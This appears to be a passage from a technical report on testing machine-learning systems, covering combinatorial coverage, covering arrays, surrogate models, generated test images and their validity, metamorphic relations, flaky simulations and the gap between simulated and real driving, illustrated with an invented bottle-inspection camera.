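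A Sobol sequence adds test points in the gaps between earlier ones. For one factor, it uses the middle of the range, then the two quarter points, then 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of the range in some order. For two factors, its first 16 points include exactly one in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. The tester can stop early or add points later, whereas for a Latin hypercube she has to choose the number of tests beforehand.

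She can then fit a surrogate model to the results. A surrogate is an approximation that takes little compute to run and predicts the outcome at untested points. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for each point. The standard deviation grows with distance from the tested points.

Suppose the surrogate predicts the score used for rare failures, where anything above 0 is an error. Point A is close to earlier tests and has a predicted score of −3 with a standard deviation of 1. Point B is far from them and has a predicted score of −4 with a standard deviation of 3. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the chance of an error is 0.13% at A and 9% at B. The tester runs B next, although its predicted score is further below 0, then refits the surrogate and chooses again.

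This works only if similar conditions lead to similar scores. A surrogate fitted to light, blur, tilt and wetness can't predict a failure that depends on an embossed logo.

### Measuring what a dataset lacks

Testers can also use combinations to examine data they already have. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all valid combinations of t levels that appear in a dataset D:

coverage = (t-way combinations in D)/(valid t-way combinations).

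As an example, Lanus and Freeman describe an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl by whether each has hair, bears live young, and lives in the ocean or the woods. Three features with two values each give 12 possible pairs of values, and the four animals contain 10 of them, so coverage is 83%. One missing pair is an egg-laying animal that lives in the ocean, which describes most fish. The other is an animal with hair that doesn't bear live young, such as a platypus. The coverage measure doesn't distinguish missing pairs that are common in the world from those that are rare.

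Five intervals per factor give 150 pairs of intervals, as in the slice search. The bottle camera's original training photographs cover at most 134 of them, or 89%. No photograph has more than 4.4 pixels of blur, so the top blur interval, from 4.8 to 6, is empty, and the 15 pairs that include it are missing. Only three photographs combine a tilt above 9 degrees with wetness above 24%, so at least one of the four pairs in that region is missing too.

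That figure is generous, because a pair counts as covered even if it appears in only one photograph. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that models also depend on how often a combination appears, and describe measures of frequency as preliminary.

Filling the gaps can take few new examples, because one example may fill several. Five photographs with 5 pixels of blur, each with a different level of light, tilt and wetness, would supply all 15 missing blur pairs. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) presents algorithms for finding such gaps and choosing data to fill them, and reports that filling them improved a model's performance for minorities.

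To compare two datasets, testers use the set difference:

set difference = (combinations in the test data but not in the training data)/(combinations in the test data).

A set difference of 0 means that the training data contains every combination in the test data, and 1 means that it contains none of them. Swapping the two datasets can change the value. If the test data contains 60 pairs, all of them among the 120 in the training data, the set difference is 0. With the datasets swapped, it is 0.5, because half of the training pairs are missing from the test data.

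### Whether missing combinations predict errors

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried this on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness (sorted into four bins), and which of 25 regions it falls into when an autoencoder, another network, compresses it into a few numbers. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values never appeared among the upright digits.

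| Rotation | Uncovered images (of 10,000) | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

Accuracy was lower on the uncovered images at every angle. The combinations also gave more information than the autoencoder region alone. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if at least one of them was, the difference in accuracy shrank, and at 90 degrees it reversed.

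But coverage doesn't guarantee a right answer, since the network was wrong on 79% of the covered images rotated 90 degrees. The result also depended on choosing the right factor. The autoencoder region is the only one of the four that changes much with rotation, and without it Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and errors. A tester who overlooks the factor that matters would get a reassuring coverage figure even if the model made many errors.

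For whole test sets, accuracy fell steadily as more of the training combinations were missing from the test data. The share of test combinations missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10% at all rotations and showed no trend, although one would expect new combinations to cause errors. Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting earlier work that found no correlation between errors and the coverage of a network's neurons. They measured coverage of the data instead, so both findings could be true.

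They also compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both scored 99% on new digits at 15 degrees. On digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first network's training data left 1,337 of 30,000 images uncovered, and the second's left 232. Accuracy on the covered images was 75% for the first network and 85% for the second. Better coverage may not explain the higher accuracy, because the second network also had a third more training images, and these included one of the three test angles. There were only 10,000 images per angle, so the test at 30 degrees apparently reused images from the second network's training data.

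Adding uncovered images to the training data did not reliably help. When Cody and colleagues trained the upright-digit network further on uncovered images alone, its average accuracy on rotated digits did not improve. Sampling more broadly from the regions that contained those images worked better.

### Aircraft in satellite images

Realistic images have no natural list of factors, so researchers use information recorded alongside them. *RarePlanes* (2020), a collection of real and synthetic overhead images, labels aircraft by 10 attributes and 33 sub-attributes. Lanus and Freeman summarise several experiments on aircraft images of this kind.

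In one experiment, a model trained on images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on northern images did no worse on southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. This fits the idea that missing combinations cause errors, but the experiment compared only two regions, which may differ in other ways. A further experiment is stronger evidence because it compared two ways of choosing data. Adding a few images from the new region improved a model more when the researchers chose them by set difference than when they chose the same number at random.

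To find out which factors matter, Lanus and colleagues removed one combination at a time from the training data and trained a new model from scratch each time, keeping the amount of data and all other settings the same. They then compared each model's performance on test images with and without the missing combination. Image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both precision (the share of detections that are real aircraft) and recall (the share of aircraft that the model finds). The season affected only recall. The steepest camera angle affected neither, so a tester could leave it out of later coverage calculations. The method takes a lot of computation, because checking all 150 pairs for the bottle camera would mean training 150 models.

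### Predicting three conditions from two

Covering arrays of strength 2 leave most three-way combinations untested. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate model to predict the results for such combinations. It applies disturbances, such as blur or altered contrast, at six levels of severity from 0 (none) to 5. Three disturbances have 6³ = 216 combinations of levels: 1 with no disturbance, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI tests the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances and predicts the results for the other 125.

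If disturbances acted independently, multiplication would be enough. A model that is right on 90% of images under one disturbance, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be right on

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

with all three. Because disturbances often interact, TestifAI instead fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to the 91 results.

Arif and colleagues tried the program on handwritten digits, small photographs, road scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions, and ran every combination to check the predictions. They report that the predicted accuracy, averaged over groups of combinations, had an error of less than 7%. Most of these groups include combinations that the program had tested, which makes prediction easier. In the harshest group, where all three severities are at least 3 and every result is a prediction, the error reached 10.9 percentage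 points.

Skipping 125 of 216 combinations saves 58% of the model runs. Ending each test once its running accuracy settled raised the saving to 62–83% on four of the tasks but made no difference on the questions. With four disturbances, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations involve two or fewer of them, so the program can skip the other 87%. Its average error was comparable to that for three disturbances. The forest's predictions were worse when Arif and colleagues trained it on the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

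A pairwise covering array for three disturbances would need 36 tests. TestifAI uses more because it tests each pair with the third disturbance switched off, so it is clear which pair caused a drop in accuracy.

The forest predicts by averaging results from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the worst of them, although a third disturbance may lower accuracy further. It will also miss a failure that appears only when three conditions coincide. Arif and colleagues recommend adding a few three-way tests when testers suspect such effects. These figures measure accuracy on altered images, not whether the combined disturbances are realistic.

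### Extreme values in machine-learning libraries

Designed tests can also find faults in the software that trains models. In *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, Herbold and Haar (2020) used the logic of boundary values to test the established libraries Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib. A smoke test checks only that a program's basic functions run without crashing, so it needs no correct answers to compare against.

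In one study, researchers wrote 22 tests and ran them on 53 classification algorithms, and ran a smaller set on 19 clustering algorithms. Each test uses valid but awkward data, such as a table of zeros or training examples that all belong to one class. The tests found 11 previously unknown bugs. Eight of them came from a single test, which uses numbers up to 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸, close to the largest that a standard 64-bit format can store, so calculations with them easily overflow. Two of the bugs could use up all available memory and crash other programs on the same computer.

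Such extreme values are unlikely in data that no one has tampered with, and the Spark developers declined to fix their bug. Herbold and Haar argue that an attacker could enter extreme values on purpose. Any application that retrains on outside data therefore has good reason to check its inputs. Eighteen of the 22 tests found nothing, but most tests run in under a second, so keeping them takes little time.

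Tests that used only the default settings could have missed six of the bugs. One of these bugs appeared with only one of 19 combinations of settings. The neural-network classifier in scikit-learn has 18 settings, and the values Herbold and Haar considered for them give more than 45 million combinations, so they changed one setting at a time, which took 33 combinations. This misses any bug that needs two unusual settings. They estimated that testing all pairs would take 1,101 combinations, but a covering array would probably need far fewer, because each test of 18 settings covers 18 × 17/2 = 153 pairs.

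### Coverage or a failure rate

A covering array guarantees coverage of the listed combinations, while a random sample gives no such guarantee. If the tester picks nine tests at random from the 81 combinations, with repeats allowed, each pair of levels has a probability of

(8/9)⁹ ≈ 0.35

of never appearing, so about 19 of the 54 pairs will be missing. This advantage disappears when tests are cheap. A thousand random draws will almost certainly include all 81 combinations. A design is therefore most useful when each test is expensive or when there are many factors. Draws from the input profile would still miss most combinations that are rare in use.

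The share of failed cases in a covering array doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. The same is true of uniform sampling, but there the tester can correct the share with weights from the input profile. She can't do that here because she has no results for the other 72 combinations.

A surrogate could fill them in, but its errors may be too large. An error of a few percentage points is acceptable when accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, but it is too large for confirming a failure rate of 0.12%. Confirming a rate that low requires a random sample from the profile or one of the weighted methods for rare failures. A Latin hypercube can also serve as a sample from the profile if the factors are independent and the tester divides each factor's range by percentile instead of into intervals of equal width.

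The methods work well in sequence. Tuncali and colleagues combine a covering array with a search in Sim-ATAV, a program for testing automated vehicles in simulation. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a parked car as the vehicle approaches. They divided the continuous factors, such as speed and colour, into levels. The four factors they considered most critical were the vehicle's speed, its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed and the model of parked car. They covered all three-way combinations of these four and all two-way combinations of the others in 195 tests, and the vehicle collided in 67 of them.

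The program then started from the tests that had come closest to a collision without having one. It varied the continuous factors by simulated annealing, a search that usually moves towards a collision but sometimes accepts a step away from it to avoid getting stuck. Up to 300 more simulations found 5 further collisions. The array found 65 violations of a requirement that the system detect visible obstacles in time, and the search found 8 more.

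*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, describes a test from the array in which the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the vehicle steered around it. The search then kept the discrete factors fixed, changed the continuous ones and found a case where the same kind of detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

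The vehicle failed 34% of the tests from the array and fewer than 2% of those from the search. The search started from tests the vehicle had passed, so the two rates don't show which method is better. Neither rate estimates how often the vehicle would crash in ordinary driving, because Tuncali and colleagues chose speeds that would challenge the brakes.

For the bottle camera, using ten bottles in each of the nine tests would take 15 hours at ten minutes per bottle. The tester could then use software-altered images to look for failures under conditions similar to those that gave the worst results, fix the problems she finds, and draw a new random sample from the input profile to estimate the failure rate.

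## Are the generated cases realistic, and who decides the right answer?

A tester who alters photographs with software will find some false failures. An altered image may show something impossible or unrecognisable, or it may be fine but have the wrong label. Searching for failures makes both problems worse, because ruining an image is often the easiest way to change a model's answer.

### Images that people can't recognise

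An ordinary program can reject invalid input, such as a negative number passed to a square-root function. An image classifier accepts any image of the right size, so one trained to name animals will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

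A valid image can still be unrealistic. Suppose the software for the invented bottle camera draws some droplets in the air beside the bottle. The image is valid because an inspector can still see whether the glass is cracked, but the production line could never produce it. The factory therefore needs to check separately whether images are realistic.

Riccio and Tonella compared five programs that generate images until a classifier's answer no longer matches the original label. From each program, they collected 100 such images for handwritten digits, 100 for house numbers and 20 for ImageNet. The original label was "5" for the digits and house numbers, and "pizza" for ImageNet. They asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing site what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and the results exclude images whose validity they disagreed on. In the table, the first figure is the share of images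 that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Program | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches of pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Faint noise in the pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a network draws the image | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
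| Feature Perturbations | Features inside a network that draws images | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves of a vector drawing | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

On average across the programs, 4% of the digits, 19% of the house numbers and about 12% of the ImageNet pictures were invalid. Changed labels were a bigger problem. Most of Sinvad's house numbers looked like house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. If the picture now shows a 1 and the classifier answers "1", Sinvad reports a failure although the classifier is right. Multiplying the percentage of valid images by the percentage of those that still showed a 5 for each program, then averaging the results, suggests that only about a third of the reported failures on house numbers were valid images of a 5.

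The problem may be smaller than the results for the house-number pictures suggest. Even DLFuzz's faint noise seemed to change half of the labels, but some of these pictures may have been hard to read before they were altered. The pictures have a low resolution and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, and the judges did not label the unaltered versions for comparison.

### Generators built on diffusion models

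*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared a diffusion model with two older kinds of image generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and rebuild them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The researchers used the same search method with all three and had 364 people judge the results. The table gives the share of reported failures that both people who judged them found valid and that still showed the original class, at the larger of two search step sizes.

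| Task | Diffusion | GAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14% | 44% | 36% |
| House numbers | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 43% | 7% | 10% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 53% | 27% | 64% |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 86% | 44% | 60% |

The diffusion model did well on photographs of objects and badly on digits. The judges confirmed only 4 of its 95 reported failures on house numbers. The VAE's two best results come from only 14 and 25 failures, because the classifier recognised few of its starting images. These figures count an image as invalid if the judges disagreed, whereas Riccio and Tonella left such images out, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

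*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, a method that gives more control over a diffusion model. It generates an image, then adjusts a small added network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while penalizing large changes to the image. People judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet pictures still showed the original class, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, an earlier diffusion-based generator, and 29% for Mimicry, which uses a GAN.

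That is a clear improvement, but it still leaves about one reported failure in five in doubt. The study was also small. The judges saw 20 pictures from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and 4 from GIFTbench, and only 20 people gave usable answers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Another weakness is that Weissl and colleagues accepted a starting image only if the classifier under test recognised the intended class, so they left out any image it already got wrong.

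### Filters that reject edge cases

Checking every image by hand is slow, so many researchers use automated measures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that some studies measure how natural generated images look with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images. Weissl and colleagues varied HyNeA's settings and found that FID had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of realism. However, FID gives one score for a whole set of images, so it can't identify which ones are invalid.

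Riccio and Tonella tested two filters that score single images, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier, and reject an image if the VAE can't rebuild it accurately. Like density-based filters, they accept images that resemble the training data.

The filters agreed with the human judges on 78% of images overall, but did much worse in some cases. The judges found 75 of DeepXplore's digits valid and 18 invalid. DAIV accepted only 10 of the valid digits but all 18 invalid ones, so a tester who relied on it would have kept 28 images, most of them unrecognisable. DeepXplore often lightens the black background of the training digits, which has little effect on whether people can read them but makes the images unlike those the filter was trained on. On ImageNet, the filters accepted every image, including those that people rejected, because the VAEs had learned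 from such varied photographs that they could rebuild almost anything.

Rejecting valid images does more harm in edge-case testing. A filter trained on the invented factory's 40,000 photographs would probably reject many images of bottles that are both wet and tilted, because only three of the photographs show one. It might also reject images with reflections from the steel guard. The tester generated images to cover these cases, so she should use the filter to decide which images an inspector checks first, and let the inspector decide which to delete. The inspector also needs to check the labels, since a generated 1 that began as a 5 can pass any filter that only tests whether digits are realistic.

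### Sources of the right answer

Most of these generators give the changed image the original's label, but several small changes together can make that label wrong. Riccio and Tonella point out that some programs limit each step but not the total change. In the bottle example, a crack may still be visible after 3 pixels of blur or after dimming, but not after both.

In a simulation, the right answer comes from how the scene was built, so a bottle generated with a crack is labelled "cracked". But the crack may be on the far side of the bottle, where the camera can't see it. If the inspection system passes that bottle, it has made a real mistake, but a better model couldn't fix it, and the factory would need a second camera. The tester should therefore record whether each crack is visible, and report the model's errors on visible cracks separately from the system's errors on all cracks.

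Comparing several models requires no labels. The original version of DeepXplore looked for inputs on which models disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. Suppose two bottle models each make errors on 2% of bottles. If the errors are independent, the models disagree on

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9%

of bottles, and both are wrong on only 0.04%. But if they learned the same shortcut from the same photographs, they may fail on the same bottles. They then never disagree, and the comparison finds none of the errors.

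People can judge cases that none of these methods settle, but they don't always agree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two judges agreed on the validity of only half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that even experts' verdicts on driving tests depend on their experience and may be subjective. For the bottle camera, two inspectors could label each doubtful image without seeing the original label or the model's answer. If they disagree, the image is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

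### Metamorphic relations and an upside-down 6

A metamorphic relation states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, a slight rotation should not change which digit a classifier sees. If T is the rotation, the relation is

model(T(x)) = model(x).

The tester can check this without knowing what x shows. If the answers differ and the relation holds for that image, at least one answer is wrong. Some relations instead specify which way the output should change. For example, widening a crack should not lower the probability that the bottle model gives to "cracked".

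Passing a metamorphic test doesn't prove that a model's answers are right. For example, a model that labels every bottle as intact passes any test that requires its answer to stay the same. Metamorphic tests therefore complement labelled tests but can't replace them.

The relation does not always hold. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a test that expects "6" would wrongly fail a classifier that answers "9". A 6 rotated by 90 degrees is halfway between the two, so the 90-degree images in Cody and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits probably include some whose original label is debatable.

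To set a limit, the tester can show people rotated digits without telling them the original label. Suppose 98% of people still see a 6 when it is rotated by 30 degrees, 96% at 60 degrees, 70% at 90 degrees and 1% at 180 degrees (invented figures). If she requires at least 95%, she can use the relation up to 60 degrees. She has to repeat this for the other digits because an 8 looks much the same upside down, while a 1 rotated by 90 degrees looks like a dash. As with the operating conditions, she should set the limit before testing starts.

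### SeFaR and changes to a scene

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, apply a metamorphic relation to meaningful features of a scene, such as the colour of a vehicle. Their program, SeFaR, starts from a requirement with a precondition and a required behaviour. For example, if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the car must not accelerate. A model that meets the requirement on the original image should still meet it after a change to a feature unrelated to the precondition.

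An expert arranges these features in a tree, with broad ones such as "vehicle in front" above narrower ones such as its type and colour. A diffusion model then edits one feature in each of 100 images, making ten versions of each image, or 1,000 tests per feature. SeFaR runs the model being tested on the edited images. When that model fails, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compares the edited image with its original and lists the differences. SeFaR groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones to choose narrower features to test next. In this way, it found that the colour teal, which the expert had not listed, caused failures.

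The expert has to decide which features are irrelevant. If the requirement is not to pass a stopped school bus, replacing the bus with an ordinary car makes the requirement meaningless.

Mozumder and colleagues tested three models: one for driving, one for an experimental NASA rover and one that finds big rocks on Mars. On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the precondition, and the model failed 16.3% of the tests. The driving model broke its requirement in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead was changed to green, and in 11.3% when it was changed to blue. For the Mars model, dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused none.

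The 16.3% failure rate leaves out several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first, broadest changes caused no failures. Other models, rather than people, decided whether each image met the precondition. For the driving images, these models were about 94.5% accurate, so their error rate of about 5.5% is close to the 6.6% of images they judged to break the precondition. If all of that 6.6% were real violations and also counted as failures, they would account for about 40% of the reported failures.

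The most dramatic result came from changing the background. One requirement is that a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left unless it is at an intersection. With an edited background, the driving model broke this requirement in about 90% of tests. Mozumder and colleagues visually inspected some of the images whose backgrounds were edited to test a different requirement, found that its precondition still held, and concluded that the model was not robust. But the model had learned from simulator images, and the editing may have changed the images' general style as well as the background. Running the editing program with an instruction to change nothing would help separate the two effects.

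### Simulated tests that pass and fail

A simulated test can also give a false result because the simulator is inconsistent. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without being changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes flakiness to physics calculations, image rendering, and concurrency, where parts of the program run at the same time and may finish in a different order.

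Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. The developers of SDC-Scissor, a test-selection program, found that 1% to 5% of their driving tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure, and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA, a widely used simulator, to be potentially flaky.

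Suppose 300 of 1,000 scenarios each have a 10% chance of failing because of the simulator. Running every scenario once will produce about 30 such failures. The tester can rerun each failed scenario ten times with the same settings and random seed. A scenario with a 10% chance of failure has a 35% chance of passing all ten reruns and a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing them all. A scenario that fails every time therefore has a repeatable cause, although the cause could still be a systematic error in the simulator.

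If a scenario fails in only some of its reruns, the tester should find out why before discarding it. Such a flaky test can reveal a fault in the system, but *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving tests, warns that the test code alone may cause the flakiness. Suppose a simulated intact bottle fails in four of ten runs. The tester saves the ten images and runs the model on each of them several times. A trained model with fixed weights and no random steps normally gives the same answer for the same image, so if its answers are stable, the variation comes from the simulator. An inspector then compares the four failed images with the six that passed. If the failed ones show badly drawn droplets, the simulator is at fault. If all ten show a normal intact bottle with slightly different droplets, the model has a real weakness, and discarding the test would hide it.

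A search program that runs each case once and keeps the failures makes flakiness worse, because it also keeps cases that failed by chance. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each case in two simulators during the search and prioritizing cases with the same result in both. Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, instead learns rules from earlier test results to help engineers sort flaky outcomes.

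### Correcting the failure rate

Subtracting false failures from the number of failures is not enough to correct the estimated failure rate. Suppose the bottle camera fails on 100 of 1,000 generated images, a rate of 10%. An inspector finds that 30 of those failures are invalid because nobody could tell from the image whether the bottle was cracked. Dividing the remaining 70 failures by 1,000 gives 7%, but this still counts the 30 invalid images as if the camera had judged them correctly.

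Some of the 900 passes are probably invalid too. The inspector checks a random sample of 90 and finds 18 invalid ones, or 20%, which suggests about 180 among all the passes. The corrected failure rate is

70/(1,000 − 30 − 180) = 70/790 ≈ 8.9%.

If 30% of the passes were invalid, the same share as among the failures, the failure rate would be 70/700, or 10%, as in the original estimate. If none were invalid, it would be 70/970, or 7.2%. With the sample of 90, the 95% confidence interval for the share of invalid passes runs from about 12% to 30%, so even with no other source of uncertainty, the failure rate could be from about 8% to 10%.

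Images don't have to be thrown out when their correct label changes. If the software has accidentally drawn a clear crack in an intact bottle, the tester can relabel the image "cracked" and score the model's answer again. She should do this for passes as well as failures, because a model that still answers "intact" passes under the original label despite missing the crack. If blurred droplets now look exactly like a crack, the inspector may decide that the image is invalid.

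Removing invalid images can also change the mix of conditions. If most of the 210 invalid images showed very wet bottles, the remaining 790 contain too few of them. The measured failure rate will then be too low if the camera does worse on wet glass. The tester can generate replacements under the same conditions until the inspector accepts them. If the software can't produce a valid image of a very wet bottle, she will have to spray real bottles and photograph them.

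## Do failures found this way predict failures in use, and what do teams do?

A tester can draw the wrong conclusion from a generated image even when it is valid, realistic and correctly labelled. The invented bottle camera might fail on software-drawn droplets but cope with real ones, or pass every test with drawn droplets and then fail on wet glass. Finding out requires comparing results on generated cases with results on real ones, which researchers have done for image classifiers and small self-driving cars.

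### Synthetic and natural changes

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They called a change synthetic if software had modified existing images, for example by adding blur, noise or fog, and natural if the test used unmodified photographs, such as a newly collected test set or neighbouring frames of a video.

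Better models tend to do better on every test, so comparing raw accuracy would make the two kinds of robustness look more closely related than they are. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed images. β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ achieve on the changed images. Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test get 68% on new photographs. A model that gets 80% on the standard test and 69% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of one percentage point.

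Robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly at best, and most training methods meant to make models robust gave no protection against natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. On newly collected photographs, several models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. One model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below zero.

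Models trained to resist adversarial noise (tiny pixel changes chosen to fool them) had an effective robustness on video frames that averaged 6.7 points in one collection and 4.9 in another. But this training lowered their accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 models among them were still less accurate on the frames than ordinary ResNet-50 models, by an average of 8.5 points in the first collection.

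These results compare models with one another, so they don't show that a failure under software blur will disappear under real blur. The natural changes in the study were mostly new photographs, objects and camera positions, which blur filters don't imitate. The smear from a moving bottle is close to what the software produces, so a tester can reasonably use software blur to look for trouble with blur, but she shouldn't take good scores on blur, noise and fog as evidence that the camera will work in another factory. Developers are often tempted to do so because, as *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out, test sets of natural changes are costly to build.

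Ordinary accuracy was a much better predictor in these experiments. Among the standard models, it predicted accuracy on a rebuilt ImageNet test set almost perfectly. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line", and Salaudeen and colleagues found exceptions to it in 2025.

### The same drive in simulation and on a real track

Comparing individual failures requires running the same test in simulation and on hardware. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) does this with a small car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of both. It tests two driving programs. The end-to-end program is a network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed. The modular program detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it.

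They also tried mixed reality, in which the physical car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor readings. Cameras around the track record the car's position so the simulator can draw each object from the right angle. At each pixel in the depth readings, the software keeps whichever surface is closer, real or virtual.

A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

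| Program and track | Physical car: failures | Simulation: failures | Mixed reality: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
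| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation and the physical car agreed in 17 of 29 pairs of runs (59%), and all 17 were successes. In the other 12 pairs, only the physical car failed in seven and only the simulation failed in five. The agreement rate doesn't depend on how the runs are paired within each row, because the simulation gave the same result for every run in a row. Mixed reality had the same number of failures as the physical car in every row.

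Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular program's failures by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. Neither the physical nor the simulated car then failed in eight runs, so the fault was in detecting obstacles, and the simulated depth sensor had been too clean to reveal it. The simulated car also moved differently, with a turning radius 45% too small on left turns. This seems to have mattered less, because the end-to-end program still failed all five runs near the bend when it drove the physical car but received only simulated sensor data.

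The 59% comes from one small car and six combinations of program and track, so it may not hold elsewhere. The end-to-end program was also trained only on real camera images, which may be why it did poorly on simulated ones. But the researchers chose these scenarios by hand. Results from a program that searches for failures may match reality even less often, because the search can also find places where the simulator is wrong.

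A similar comparison in *Mind the Gap!* (2021) had already found critical shortcomings in simulated testing, even with a faithful digital copy of the car. The wider literature rarely establishes which shortcomings matter. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Using several families still doesn't show which differences change a test from pass to fail, and more realistic images may not make a simulator's test results more reliable.

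The survey distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't recur in reality, from false confidence, which comes from a simulator that is too easy. A tester who rechecks only the simulated failures measures the false alarms and learns nothing about false confidence. Suppose the bottle camera fails on 100 of 1,000 generated images. The tester recreates the conditions of 50 failures and 50 passes with real bottles, choosing both at random. The camera fails again on 30 of the 50 failures and on 1 of the 50 passes. For the whole test, she would expect

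100 × 0.60 + 900 × 0.02 = 78

real failures, of which the generated images had revealed 60, or 77%. But 1 in 50 is a very uncertain rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 11%. The 900 passes could therefore hide almost no real failures or nearly 100. Rechecking more of the passes would improve the estimate most, although they are the duller half of the work.

### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

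Fixing failures that do recur in use may still not help much, because they may be only a small part of what can go wrong. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In both, a self-driving vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The cases differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are, and within each case all kinds are equally common.

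| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between two surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Average appearances of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that appear | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind that appeared | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

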